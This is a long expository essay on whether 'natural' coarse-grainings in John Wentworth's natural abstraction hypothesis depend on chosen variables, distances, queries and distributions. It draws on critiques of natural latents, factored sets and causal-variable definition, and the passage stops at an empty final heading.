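# The choices of variables, distance and queries behind "natural" coarse-grainings

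## What must be fixed before a summary can be called natural?

A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many detailed states of a system to one summary state. The textbook example is a gas in a closed box. Its complete description, called the microstate, gives three position coordinates and three velocity components for every molecule, which comes to more than 10²³ numbers for a litre of air. An engineer who wants to know whether the box will hold needs only the pressure, volume and temperature. These quantities are called macrovariables, and they leave out nearly all the detail. An enormous number of microstates share the same values of these variables. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT (where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant), relates the macrovariables without referring to any single molecule.

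The same gas can be coarse-grained in many other ways, such as by adding up the speeds of all the molecules that were in the left half of the box last Tuesday. That sum is a single number, like the temperature, but nobody has a use for it. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this difference comes from the world itself, because physical systems have compact summaries that a wide range of minds will converge on using. Critics reply that every definition of such a summary starts from inputs that someone chose, and that a different choice might have produced a different summary.

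### The hypothesis and the short argument for it

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about quantum states. To specify human values for a machine, someone therefore has to connect those high-level concepts both to physics and to the machine's own concepts. If very different minds arrive at the same concepts, this becomes much easier.

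Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. He regards the first two as matters for experiment and hopes for theorems about convergence.

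Summaries can be useful without different minds converging on them. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of the programme, illustrates this with a gear. One mind might track the gear's rotational speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights smoothly gives a continuous family of summaries. For the hypothesis to hold, most minds must settle on a roughly discrete set that includes rotational speed and temperature but excludes the weighted sums. Chan and colleagues found no theorem showing that they do.

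In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth observed that a baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough estimate, a learner with no prior idea of what counts as a concept would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images. The baby must therefore have narrowed the candidate concepts to a tiny set before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans share a set of candidate concepts, but much weaker evidence that minds in general do, because humans also have similar brains.

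The argument for abstractability rests on locality, noise and chaos. Physical things interact directly only with their neighbours, so an influence on something distant has to pass through everything in between, and noise wipes out some of the detail at each stage. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor don't affect anything more than a few microns away, yet the numbers reach the screen. Chaos has a similar effect over time. In a box of perfectly elastic balls, collisions amplify a very small uncertainty about the starting positions until an observer can predict only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, which never change. These are, up to a change of variables, the quantities in the ideal gas law.

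Convergence requires the further premise that most minds need to predict mostly the same distant things. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movements of its individual hairs, and the same is true of nearly any other creature with an interest in the cat.

### Entropy, mediation and redundancy

The formal versions of the hypothesis use a little information theory. For example, two chunks of gas with microstates X₁ and X₂ might be in the same box at thermal equilibrium, far enough apart that their molecules do not interact directly. An observer who has not yet measured the gas assigns a probability to each possible microstate.

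The entropy of a variable X measures the observer's uncertainty about it in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once the observer knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells the observer about the other:

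I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is symmetric in X and Y and never negative. It is positive for the two chunks of gas, because an observer who measures one chunk learns the temperature and can better predict the other.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a good summary by two conditions. Call the summary Λ, and let it be the temperature. Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent of one another once the observer knows the summary:

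P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), or equivalently I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0

Redundancy is the condition that one can work out the summary from any one part alone:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, so a small error ε replaces the zeros. A summary that meets both is called a natural latent. In statistics, a latent is an unobserved variable used to explain the data. Temperature is a natural latent to a good approximation, because it can be estimated from either chunk and, once it is known, the motion of molecules in one chunk gives no information about the other.

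Neither condition is enough by itself. The whole microstate X₁ satisfies mediation trivially, because an observer who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. But X₁ keeps far too much detail, and it fails redundancy because it can't be reconstructed from X₂. A constant, such as the number 7, satisfies redundancy trivially but fails mediation, because it leaves the correlation between the chunks unexplained. The chunks also have to be large enough. Redundancy fails if they are individual molecules, because a single molecule's velocity gives a very poor estimate of the temperature.

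Wentworth and Lorell prove from these conditions that any summary satisfying mediation determines any summary satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, anything that can be computed from either part alone is shared by both parts, and everything they share has to pass through the mediating summary. Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each explains the connection between the two parts with some mediating variable. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of his only if she could compute it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

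The result tolerates error, as Wentworth and Lorell's worked example shows. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes each batch's median result (the face that came up more often). An observer who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

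This theorem guarantees translation between agents' concepts but doesn't show that agents will converge on the same ones. Bob might know the gas's entire microstate and never form a concept of temperature, even though the temperature Alice uses would still be a function of what he knows. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but do not prove, that predictors with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation.

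An older strand of the work approaches the matter through distance. It begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that makes what lies inside it independent of what lies outside it:

I(inside; outside | B) = 0

For example, while a box is sealed, its contents affect the rest of the world only through its walls. The walls, together with the state of the contents when someone closes the box and when someone opens it, therefore form a blanket. Blankets can also nest inside one another, such as successive shells of air around a hot toaster.

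Wentworth's Telephone theorem, from *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), describes what information survives many such layers. Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a chain in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Then I(M₀; Mₙ), the information that Mₙ contains about M₀, never increases with n. Since it cannot be negative, it converges to a limit. Near the limit, each layer must pass on almost all the information it has received about M₀, and Wentworth argues that only deterministic constraints can do this. These are quantities fₙ(Mₙ) that take the same value in one layer as in the next, with a probability that approaches 1. If the layers are snapshots of a gas at successive times, the quantities are its energy, volume and number of molecules.

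The limit may be zero or large, and the theorem does not constrain how many numbers are needed to write down the surviving information. Wentworth once described abstractability as "basically proven" based on this line of work. Chan and colleagues, who wrote out a full proof of the theorem, rejected that description because abstractability is a claim about low dimension. They do accept, based on examples, that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries.

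### What the definitions take as given

Temperature comes out as natural in all of this, but only after somebody has supplied the following.

- A list of variables. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on X₁ and X₂, and they have no meaning until someone has divided the system into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume outright that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to do it. In the slides of a talk, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth reports it as an empirical finding that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". Chan and colleagues object that a different choice of variables can change which information is redundant.

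- A causal graph. Markov blankets, as Wentworth uses them, are cuts through a graph, and he starts by supposing a giant causal model of the universe's low-level physics.

- A notion of distance. In the Telephone theorem "far away" means "many blankets out", and Wentworth allows any nested sequence of blankets "which we please". Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put to him the case of a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everybody inside. Wentworth agreed that if one draws the blankets along a different direction, one may get a different abstraction.

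- A set of queries, meaning the questions that the summary must answer. In *Public Static*, an earlier essay, Wentworth builds a summary by taking a detailed model and a set of queries and keeping exactly the information that bears on them. For a gas, one query might be whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume one cubic metre and the temperature 110 kelvin. He concedes that a free choice of queries is a kind of cheating, since anything at all counts as a map of anything else if one asks only the questions it happens to answer. His remedy is to admit only questions about variables far away, which hands the problem over to the notion of distance.

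- A probability distribution over the system's states. Entropy and mutual information are properties of a distribution, and the same box of gas yields different values for observers who start with different knowledge. Suppose one of them already knows the temperature exactly. For that observer the two chunks are independent from the outset, I(X₁; X₂) = 0, and the only natural latent left is a constant.

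Few definitions need the whole list. Defining a natural latent requires a division into parts and a distribution, but no graph or distance. Chan and colleagues count this as a real advantage of the later, redundancy-based definitions over the Telephone theorem. The definition still involves a choice of queries, because requiring a summary to make the parts independent assumes that the questions worth answering are those about one part that another part could help answer.

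### Relative, free to vary, or actually varied

Physicists and philosophers have had much the same argument about entropy. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015), the physicist Carlo Rovelli considers the objection that a physical fact such as the second law of thermodynamics (that entropy does not decrease) cannot depend on a choice of coarse-graining which seems "subjective and arbitrary". This objection conflates three charges that also recur in criticism of natural abstractions. The first is that the summary is relative to an input, so changing the input may change the summary. The second is that an observer is free to vary the input, because physics does not determine it. The third is that different observers would in fact choose different inputs and end up with different summaries.

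A quantity can be relative to something without being anyone's free choice. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, compare thermodynamics with special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame, but all observers agree on it once the frame is specified. They treat the mixing of two gases in the same way. An experimenter with membranes that let one gas through and block the other could have extracted work from the separated gases, and for that experimenter entropy rises by nR ln 2 when they mix. For an experimenter with no means of telling the gases apart, it does not rise. The difference depends on the experimenters' physical resources, not their opinions. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that the distinction between relative and absolute need not match the one between subjective and objective. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics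 is not subjective, but relational*, agree that thermodynamics is relational, but find the distinction between subjective and objective too coarse to be of much use. They prefer to ask whether a given concept is epistemic, relational or relative to an agent's means.

Rovelli's answer, which he also gives in *Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013), is that the coupling between two physical systems fixes the coarse-graining. The way a second system interacts with a gas determines which of the gas's variables affect that system, regardless of what anyone knows or prefers. If that is right, nobody is free to choose the coarse-graining for a given pair of systems.

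This does not mean that observers will agree. Robertson and Prunkl mention that a flower looks different to a human and to a bumblebee, and neither chose its visual system. Rovelli's picture allows much larger differences. For him, different coarse-grainings correspond to different possible subsystems, and he describes two subsystems coupled to the same surroundings so that entropy increases in opposite directions of time for each. Both descriptions are objective, but the two subsystems would share very few macrovariables.

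People who are free to choose the variables, distance and queries can still agree on them. Physicists, for example, could summarise a gas by where its molecules were on an arbitrary past day, but none do. Even without a law compelling them, many kinds of minds may choose similar inputs if they face similar problems.

The charges therefore threaten different parts of the hypothesis. The definitions plainly make a summary relative to an input, and a defender can admit this for every item on the list, as long as they name the input whenever they call a summary natural. Freedom to vary the input is more serious for Wentworth's hope that human concepts can be "precisely and unambiguously specified", since a specification with a free parameter is ambiguous until someone sets the parameter. But convergence fails only if the inputs differ enough from mind to mind to change the summary. To refute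 it, a critic has to describe two minds that could plausibly exist in the same environment and would divide it up differently or ask different questions about it.

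## Does describing the same system differently change its summary?

Two particles of equal mass sit on a line. An observer can describe this system by the two positions, X₁ and X₂, or by the centre of mass, R = (X₁ + X₂)/2, and the separation, D = X₁ − X₂. Each pair determines the other, so the two descriptions carry the same information, and physicists use both. Chan, Lang and Jenner use this example in *Natural Abstractions* to argue that a system's redundant information, and therefore its summary, can depend on which description we choose.

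### Particles and bits

Suppose that each position follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9, as if a stiff spring joined the particles. The mutual information between two normal variables with correlation ρ is

I(X₁; X₂) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) = −½ log₂ 0.19 ≈ 1.20 bits

In the other description, the covariance of R and D is half the difference between the variances of X₁ and X₂, which is zero here. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so I(R; D) = 0. The correlation between the particles now appears mainly in the variance of D, which is 0.2 instead of the 2 that unrelated particles would give.

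The cancellation is not always this complete. If one particle is twice as heavy as the other, the centre of mass and the separation share about 0.004 bits. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's version, both particles are on the same side of the origin. If each is equally likely to be anywhere within one unit of the origin on that side, the positions share exactly one bit, the side, which is a natural latent. The centre of mass and the separation still share about 0.44 bits, because the separation has to be small when the centre of mass is close to either end of its range. But the side can't be inferred from the separation, so it is no longer redundant, and the new pair of variables has no exact natural latent.

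An example with bits shows the same thing with less arithmetic. Let X₁ and X₂ be two copies of one fair coin flip. The flip is a one-bit natural latent, since either copy reveals it and knowing it determines both copies. Suppose we instead describe the system by the first bit and the XOR of the two, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The XOR is always 0, so it shares no information with the first bit, and the only natural latent left is a constant. The reverse recoding can create a natural latent. A fair coin flip and a switch stuck at 0 have no natural latent except a constant, but replacing the switch's state with its XOR with the coin flip gives two identical bits, whose shared value is a natural latent.

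*Finite Factored Sets* (2021), a talk by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts the ways to write a set of states as a product of separate variables, which Garrabrant calls factorizations. Three yes-or-no questions split the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 evenly: whether the first bit is 1, whether the second bit is 1, and whether the two match. The answers to any two of these questions identify the state, so there are three ways to divide the system into two variables. If the two bits are always identical, only one of the three yields a one-bit natural latent. A system of eight states has 1,681 factorizations, and one of sixteen states has 181,880,899,201 (both counts include the trivial factorization, which leaves the system whole).

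### Copying a variable

Before he turned to natural latents, Wentworth defined redundant information by a procedure called resampling. It starts from an actual state of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ, picks one variable at random, and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. Any information about the starting state that remains after many repetitions counts as redundant. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and usually want it to lose all trace of its starting point quickly, but Wentworth is interested in the information that survives. If the variables are small patches of a turning gear, the gear's rotational velocity survives because the other patches always determine it, while the velocity of a single atom is lost the first time its patch is resampled.

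Which information survives depends on how many variables contain it. Suppose A, B and C are independent fair coins, and let X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C). When the procedure redraws X₁, it recovers A from X₂, but B is random. When it redraws X₂, it recovers A from X₁, but C is random. Only one bit survives, the value of A. Adding a third variable X₃, a copy of X₁, preserves B as well, because when either copy is redrawn, the other still contains B. Two bits now survive, although the system consists of the same three coins. Adding a copy of X₂ as well would preserve all three bits, while merging everything into a single variable would preserve none.

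Natural latents are also sensitive to copying. A is a natural latent for X₁ and X₂ alone. Once the copy X₃ is included, a summary must contain both A and B to make X₁ and X₃ independent, but X₂ does not determine B, so no exact natural latent exists for the three variables. Under Wentworth's older definition, the same copy enlarges the summary instead.

### What the translation theorems need

The theorems in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper guarantee that one agent's concepts are functions of another's, which might seem to remove the problem.

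The central theorem, that any mediating summary determines any redundant one, has a short proof when both conditions hold exactly. Let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ be a quantity that each part determines, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once Λ is fixed, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both are equal to Λ′, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Fixing Λ therefore fixes Λ′, so H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0. When the conditions hold only approximately and there are two parts, H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

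The theorem implies that a natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant quantity, meaning that it determines every other redundant quantity. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, and Wentworth and Lorell call them isomorphic. They differ only in how they express the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Such a quantity need not exist. An exact natural latent requires some function of X₁ that always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given its value. The correlated particles have no exact natural latent, even before anyone recodes their positions. Only constant functions of the two positions always agree, and conditioning on a constant leaves the positions dependent, since they share 1.20 bits of information.

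The guarantee that Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's mediator depends on the two agents agreeing or converging on a way to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, an assumption stressed by Wentworth and Lorell. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this.

Without that assumption the guarantee fails, as the identical bits show. Suppose Alice divides the system into the first bit and the second bit, while Bob divides it into the first bit and the XOR. They agree on the probability of every state, so no observation could settle who is right. Alice's natural latent is the coin flip. Bob's two variables are independent, so a constant can serve as his mediator, and the coin flip can't be recovered from a constant. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply here because Bob's constant doesn't mediate between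 Alice's parts.

Bob can still work out Alice's concept. His variables determine hers, so if she explains how she divides the system, he can compute her two bits and find the coin flip himself. The theorem requires the agents to have one pair of parts in common for each concept they hope to translate, but they may disagree about other observables. The theorems prove uniqueness for each division separately. They do not rank the divisions or relate the natural latent of one to that of another.

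An agent could use many natural latents without any problem. For example, the general features of cats are redundant across the world's cats, a particular cat's genome is redundant across its cells, and an agent could use both. The problem arises when one way of dividing a system into variables yields a summary and another way of dividing the same system yields none. *Natural Abstractions* allows that many practical cases may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but it presents this as very speculative, with no good theory known for finding that choice.

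### Cutting the world up by place

Wentworth replied to the review that the world determines the choice of variables. Physical influences are local, and he expects the resulting causal structure to favor one way of dividing up the world so strongly that different agents' abstractions will converge. On this view, it makes no sense to define a variable by mixing the states of five patches of spacetime that are far apart, and an agent's senses wouldn't normally deliver them mixed in that way. The state within each patch can still be described in different ways, but he argues that this freedom is harmless.

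For mediation and redundancy he is right about the freedom within patches. If g and h are reversible, then

I(g(X₁); h(X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

and the same holds for every conditional entropy in the definition of a natural latent. One observer might record the first particle's position in metres and another the cube of its position in feet. The two positions still share 1.20 bits. The recodings that caused trouble earlier, the centre of mass and the XOR, both combine one part with another.

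Locality doesn't say how large the patches should be, and size affects how natural a summary looks. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, knowing one batch of 1,000 flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. If each batch is a single flip, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1, so the result is hardly redundant. They also note that, for 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, treating every roll as a separate variable gives a poor bound on the error, while grouping the rolls into two blocks of 500 gives a much better one. A defender can reasonably reply that any sufficiently large blocks will do, so agents who choose different sizes will still find the same bias.

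Resampling needs another fix, because two tightly coupled variables can preserve information that appears nowhere else. Wentworth's fix is to redraw small groups of variables together. The three coins A, B and C illustrate this, and the table shows which information survives.

| Variables in the description | Redrawing one at a time | Redrawing two at a time |
|---|---|---|
| (A, B), (A, C) | 1 bit: A | 0 bits |
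| (A, B), (A, C), one copy of (A, B) | 2 bits: A and B | 1 bit: A |
| (A, B), (A, C), two copies of (A, B) | 2 bits: A and B | 2 bits: A and B |

Redrawing pairs fixes the case with one copy. The procedure eventually redraws both variables that hold B together, which erases B, while A survives because a third variable holds it. But a second copy of (A, B) brings the problem back, and in the original system without copies, redrawing pairs erases A as well. In examples like these, a coin's value survives exactly when more variables hold it than the procedure redraws at once. The group size is therefore a threshold for how much repetition counts as redundancy, and someone has to choose it. The choice may matter little in a very large system, since temperature appears in so many chunks of a gas that any modest threshold gives the same answer. Wentworth had infinitely many variables in mind when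 he discussed resampling finite groups.

Erik Jenner, who co-wrote the review, understood the defence as a claim that any reasonable change of variables breaks down into local changes, each involving only a few variables, and that resampling larger groups makes such changes harmless. He tentatively doubted that every reasonable change breaks down this way. He gave the example of describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it.

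Suppose an object has 1,000 particles of equal mass, and each particle's position is the object's location S plus a small independent jitter. If S and the jitter are normally distributed with variances of 0.9 and 0.1, any two particles' positions have a correlation of 0.9, as before. All the particles together give 6.57 bits of information about S, and either half of them gives 6.07, so the location is highly redundant, as one would expect. Jenner's description instead uses the centre of mass and the particles' displacements from it. The displacements give no information about S, because S cancels when one subtracts the centre of mass, so all 6.57 bits are in the centre of mass. The location therefore fails the redundancy condition in this description, even though the centre of mass nearly equals S.

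Wentworth's rule excludes this description because the centre of mass combines particles from many places. Jenner acknowledged that Wentworth seemed to have a narrower notion of "reasonable" than the set of all descriptions physicists might want to use. Their real disagreement is therefore about which descriptions count as reasonable. If reasonable means local, Wentworth's reply works for the centre of mass, but only because the locality requirement rules that description out. Whether physics determines what counts as local is a separate question.

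Jenner also thought that a local change could affect what is redundant, even if it involved fewer variables than the procedure redraws at once. A small example supports this. Suppose four variables each hold the same coin flip, and the procedure redraws three at a time. The flip survives because the fourth variable always restores it. If we replace one of the four with its XOR with a neighbour, the change involves only two variables, but the replaced variable is now always 0 and only three still hold the flip. The procedure can redraw those three together, and the flip is then lost.

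His other worry was that many local changes, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, add up to a change involving many variables. For example, take a row of N bits that all equal one coin flip. Working from the right-hand end, we can replace every bit except the first with its XOR with the neighbour on its left. Each step is reversible and involves only two adjacent bits. Afterwards, the first bit holds the result of the flip and the other N − 1 are all 0, so none of the redundancy remains. The new description is also a reasonable one, since physicists do much the same with a row of magnetic atoms when they record where the magnetisation flips instead of which way each atom points.

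Every new variable in that row depends on just two neighbours, so a ban on mixing distant patches wouldn't exclude this recoding. Wentworth needs the stronger rule that no variable may straddle a boundary between patches. Large patches could give him most of what he wants, because most of the XORs would then fall inside a single patch, where recoding is harmless. The patches must still be fixed before anyone chooses the variables.

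### Treating every function as a variable

Garrabrant approached the problem through the study of cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods for inferring causal relationships from the dependences among a given collection of variables. In the MIRI talk, Garrabrant objects that much of the work is already done when the method is "given a collection of variables", because they tell it how to divide up the world. He proposes ignoring which variables came with the problem and considering all functions of the system's state equally.

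Garrabrant (2021) worked this out for finite sets in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, and Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) recast it in terms of probability in *Factored space models*. Lang, who co-wrote the review, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. A factored space is a set of states Ω written as a product of factors, Ω₁ × Ω₂ × …, which one can think of as independent sources of randomness. A variable is any function on Ω, and its history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. A more elaborate definition extends the result to independence given a third variable.

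One advantage of factored spaces is that a system's details and its summary can appear in the same model, which is difficult with causal graphs. Let Y be the average of many quantities X, and let Z be a noisy measurement of Y. Once either X or Y is known, the other provides no further information about Z. The standard rule for reading independence off a graph would then imply that Z is unrelated to both, which is false. No causal graph can exactly represent both of these conditional independences and Z's dependence on X and Y, but a factored space can. The same difficulty arises whenever a macrovariable such as temperature is a function of the microstate.

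The framework can also distinguish some descriptions of the same system. For two fair coins X₁ and X₂, the first coin is independent of the second and also of their XOR, so the probabilities alone don't favour either pairing. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the independence of X₁ and the XOR depends on a coin being exactly fair. If the second coin comes up 0 with probability 51%, X₁ and the XOR share about 0.0003 bits of information, while X₁ and X₂ remain independent. (The paper biases the first coin instead, but that leaves X₁ and the XOR independent.) Structural independence holds for X₁ and X₂ but not for X₁ and the XOR, because the history of the XOR includes both coins.

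In the talk, Garrabrant also tries to infer which variables are basic. Suppose that X is independent of Z = X XOR Y, that this is no coincidence, and that Z is not constant. Then the histories of X and Z share no factors. Y and Z determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or Z, and therefore in Y's. If X and Y had the same history, it would contain Z's, because Z is a function of X and Y. That is impossible, because Z's history shares no factors with X's and, since Z is not constant, isn't empty. So X's history is strictly smaller than Y's, and Garrabrant concludes that X comes before Y. He regards this as an inference about concepts as well as time, with X the more primitive property and Y a derived one.

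This argument does not always give an answer. If it did, nobody would have to choose the variables. With two exactly fair, independent coins, any two of the three variables (the coins and their XOR) are independent, so the argument would prove that each coin comes before the other. One has to dismiss some of this independence as coincidence, but one can't tell which from the probabilities. More generally, Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. In the talk, a conclusion therefore counts only if it is true in every model that fits the facts.

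In the talk's main illustration, the Game of Life, Garrabrant supplies the factors himself. The game is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbours. He takes the starting state of each cell as a factor, so the history of a later cell is the square of starting cells that can influence it, which resembles the region of the past from which light could have reached an event. The histories are local because he built the factors out of cells. When an audience member asked how he knew that the game had this structure, Garrabrant answered that he had defined it, and that otherwise there would be an enormous number of factorizations to choose from.

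Even a unique factorization would not supply the parts that a natural latent needs. Suppose a biased coin X₁ lands on 1 with probability 0.6, and a machine copies the result to X₂ with a 5% chance of error. The coin and its copy share about 0.69 bits. The error, which is the XOR of X₁ and X₂, is independent of the coin but not of the copy. Garrabrant's method sensibly places the coin before the copy, and the natural factors are the coin and the error. But factors are independent by definition, so they share no information and their only natural latent is a constant. To recover the shared information, someone must choose the coin and the copy as the parts. A variable's history shows which sources of randomness it draws on, but does not determine which variables' connection a summary should explain.

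## Is there a correct set of variables for a causal model?

Wentworth expects the world's causal structure to favour one way of dividing the world into variables. But we have to choose a causal graph's variables before we can draw its arrows, and different variables can give different arrows.

A structural causal model consists of a list of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out. For example, let X₁ be the setting of a heater and X₂ the temperature of the room:

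X₁ = E₁

X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + E₂

Here E₁ reflects the habits of whoever sets the heater, E₂ reflects the weather, and the two are independent. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Turning the heater up by 10 raises the temperature by 5 degrees, but warming the room with a fire does not move the heater's dial, so the graph has an arrow from X₁ to X₂.

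Suppose someone instead describes the room by the heater setting and a corrected temperature, Y₂ = X₂ − 0.5·X₁, which subtracts the heater's contribution. Y₂ equals E₂ whatever anyone does to the heater, so the new graph has no arrow from X₁ to Y₂. Both descriptions contain the same information. The second is also fairly reasonable, since economists routinely correct wages for inflation.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept this dependence. They call the modeller's choice of variables subjective, but say that once it is made, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. The philosopher James Woodward defines causation through interventions, and his definition is also relative to a choice of variables. As Frederick Eberhardt quotes it, one variable is a direct cause of another only "with respect to some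 variable set V". An intervention on the first must be able to change the second while other interventions hold the rest of V fixed.

The arrows in a causal model are therefore relative to its list of variables, but that alone doesn't make them less objective. The question for natural abstractions is whether anything favours one list over another.

### Two descriptions of two particles

Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers pairs of particles on a line. Their positions P₁ and P₂ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and each particle stays where it is unless something moves it. He then redescribes each pair by

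C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

C and D together determine the positions, and they obey an equally simple law, since each keeps its value until something acts on the system.

Whether an action counts as one change or two depends on the variables used to describe it, even though moving one particle seems simpler than changing C alone. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Setting C to 4 while leaving D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4.

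The descriptions do differ in one respect, because the one that uses C and D violates the causal Markov condition. This condition connects causal graphs to probabilities. If a model includes all common causes, it requires each variable to be independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. The positions are not causes of C and D, because C and D are the same facts under another description.

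Changing the variables can also make a graph more complicated. Suppose A causes B through the equation B = 3A + noise. If we replace A and B with C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, the single arrow becomes a loop in which C and D depend on each other, with correlated noise terms. When Spirtes wrote, no known method could reliably learn a graph from data if the graph might contain both loops and hidden common causes.

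The sum P₁ + P₂ and the difference P₁ − P₂ also satisfy the Markov condition, since they are independent and each keeps its value until something acts on it. The condition therefore does not single out the positions. Spirtes notes that a linear system with normally distributed noise always has infinitely many sets of variables that satisfy the condition.

If the positions were uniformly rather than normally distributed, the sum and difference would no longer be independent, for the same reason that the centre of mass and the separation are dependent in Chan, Lang and Jenner's example. When at most one of the independent sources in a linear mixture is normal, independence identifies the sources uniquely, apart from their order and units. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose using independent components to detect badly defined variables.

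### Interventions, simplicity and place

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. (The title alludes to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour word.) Such a model has the form x = Bx + e, where the matrix B lists the direct effects and e is the noise. If y = Tx is a reversible recoding, substitution gives

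y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te

This is another linear model, and its matrix has the same eigenvalues, so if one system settles into an equilibrium, so does the other. Eberhardt assumes the noise is drawn once for each case and stays constant while the system settles. He does not know whether the result holds for models with new noise at every step.

He asks whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler models, could help to choose between such descriptions. The heated room shows the difficulty with interventions. For X₁ and Y₂, the formula gives

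Y₂ = 0.5·X₁ + (E₂ − 0.5·E₁)

If nobody intervenes, X₁ equals E₁ and this reduces to Y₂ = E₂, as before. However, the model now has an arrow from X₁ to Y₂. The two models fit the same observations but refer to different actions. In the model without the arrow, someone turns the heater up by 10 and the temperature rises by 5, which leaves Y₂ unchanged. In the model with the arrow, changing X₁ while leaving Y₂ alone at that moment requires adding 5 degrees from another source before the room responds to the heater. The heater then adds its usual 5 degrees, and Y₂ rises by 5. We can't use interventions to choose between these models without first specifying which action counts as changing X₁ alone.

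Simplicity favours A and B over the loop between C and D, but it favours variables with no arrows between them even more. In a linear model without loops, one can always solve for the noise terms and use them as the variables. If they are independent, the resulting graph has no arrows. For the heated room, these variables are X₁ and Y₂, so in the simplest causal model of the room, the heater affects nothing. Garrabrant's independent factors had a similar drawback, since they left no shared information for a summary to capture.

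Spirtes also considers a tie-breaker based on location, much like Wentworth's. To set C to a chosen value without changing D, someone would have to move each particle by an amount that depends on the other's position. Doing this at a single instant would require a faster-than-light signal. Spirtes grants that this might make the positions the right variables for the particles, but he doubts that it helps with most causal questions. Intelligence and personality don't have separate locations, and neither do GDP and inflation. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug usually don't know in advance which variable they are manipulating.

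Even for the particles, the argument rules out only setting C, not shifting it. Pressing a lever with one arm twice as long as the other could move the first particle two units to the left and the second particle one unit to the right. This would lower C by 3 and leave D unchanged, wherever the particles started. Someone who could reach only the lever could easily change C but couldn't change P₁ alone.

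### Woodward's criteria

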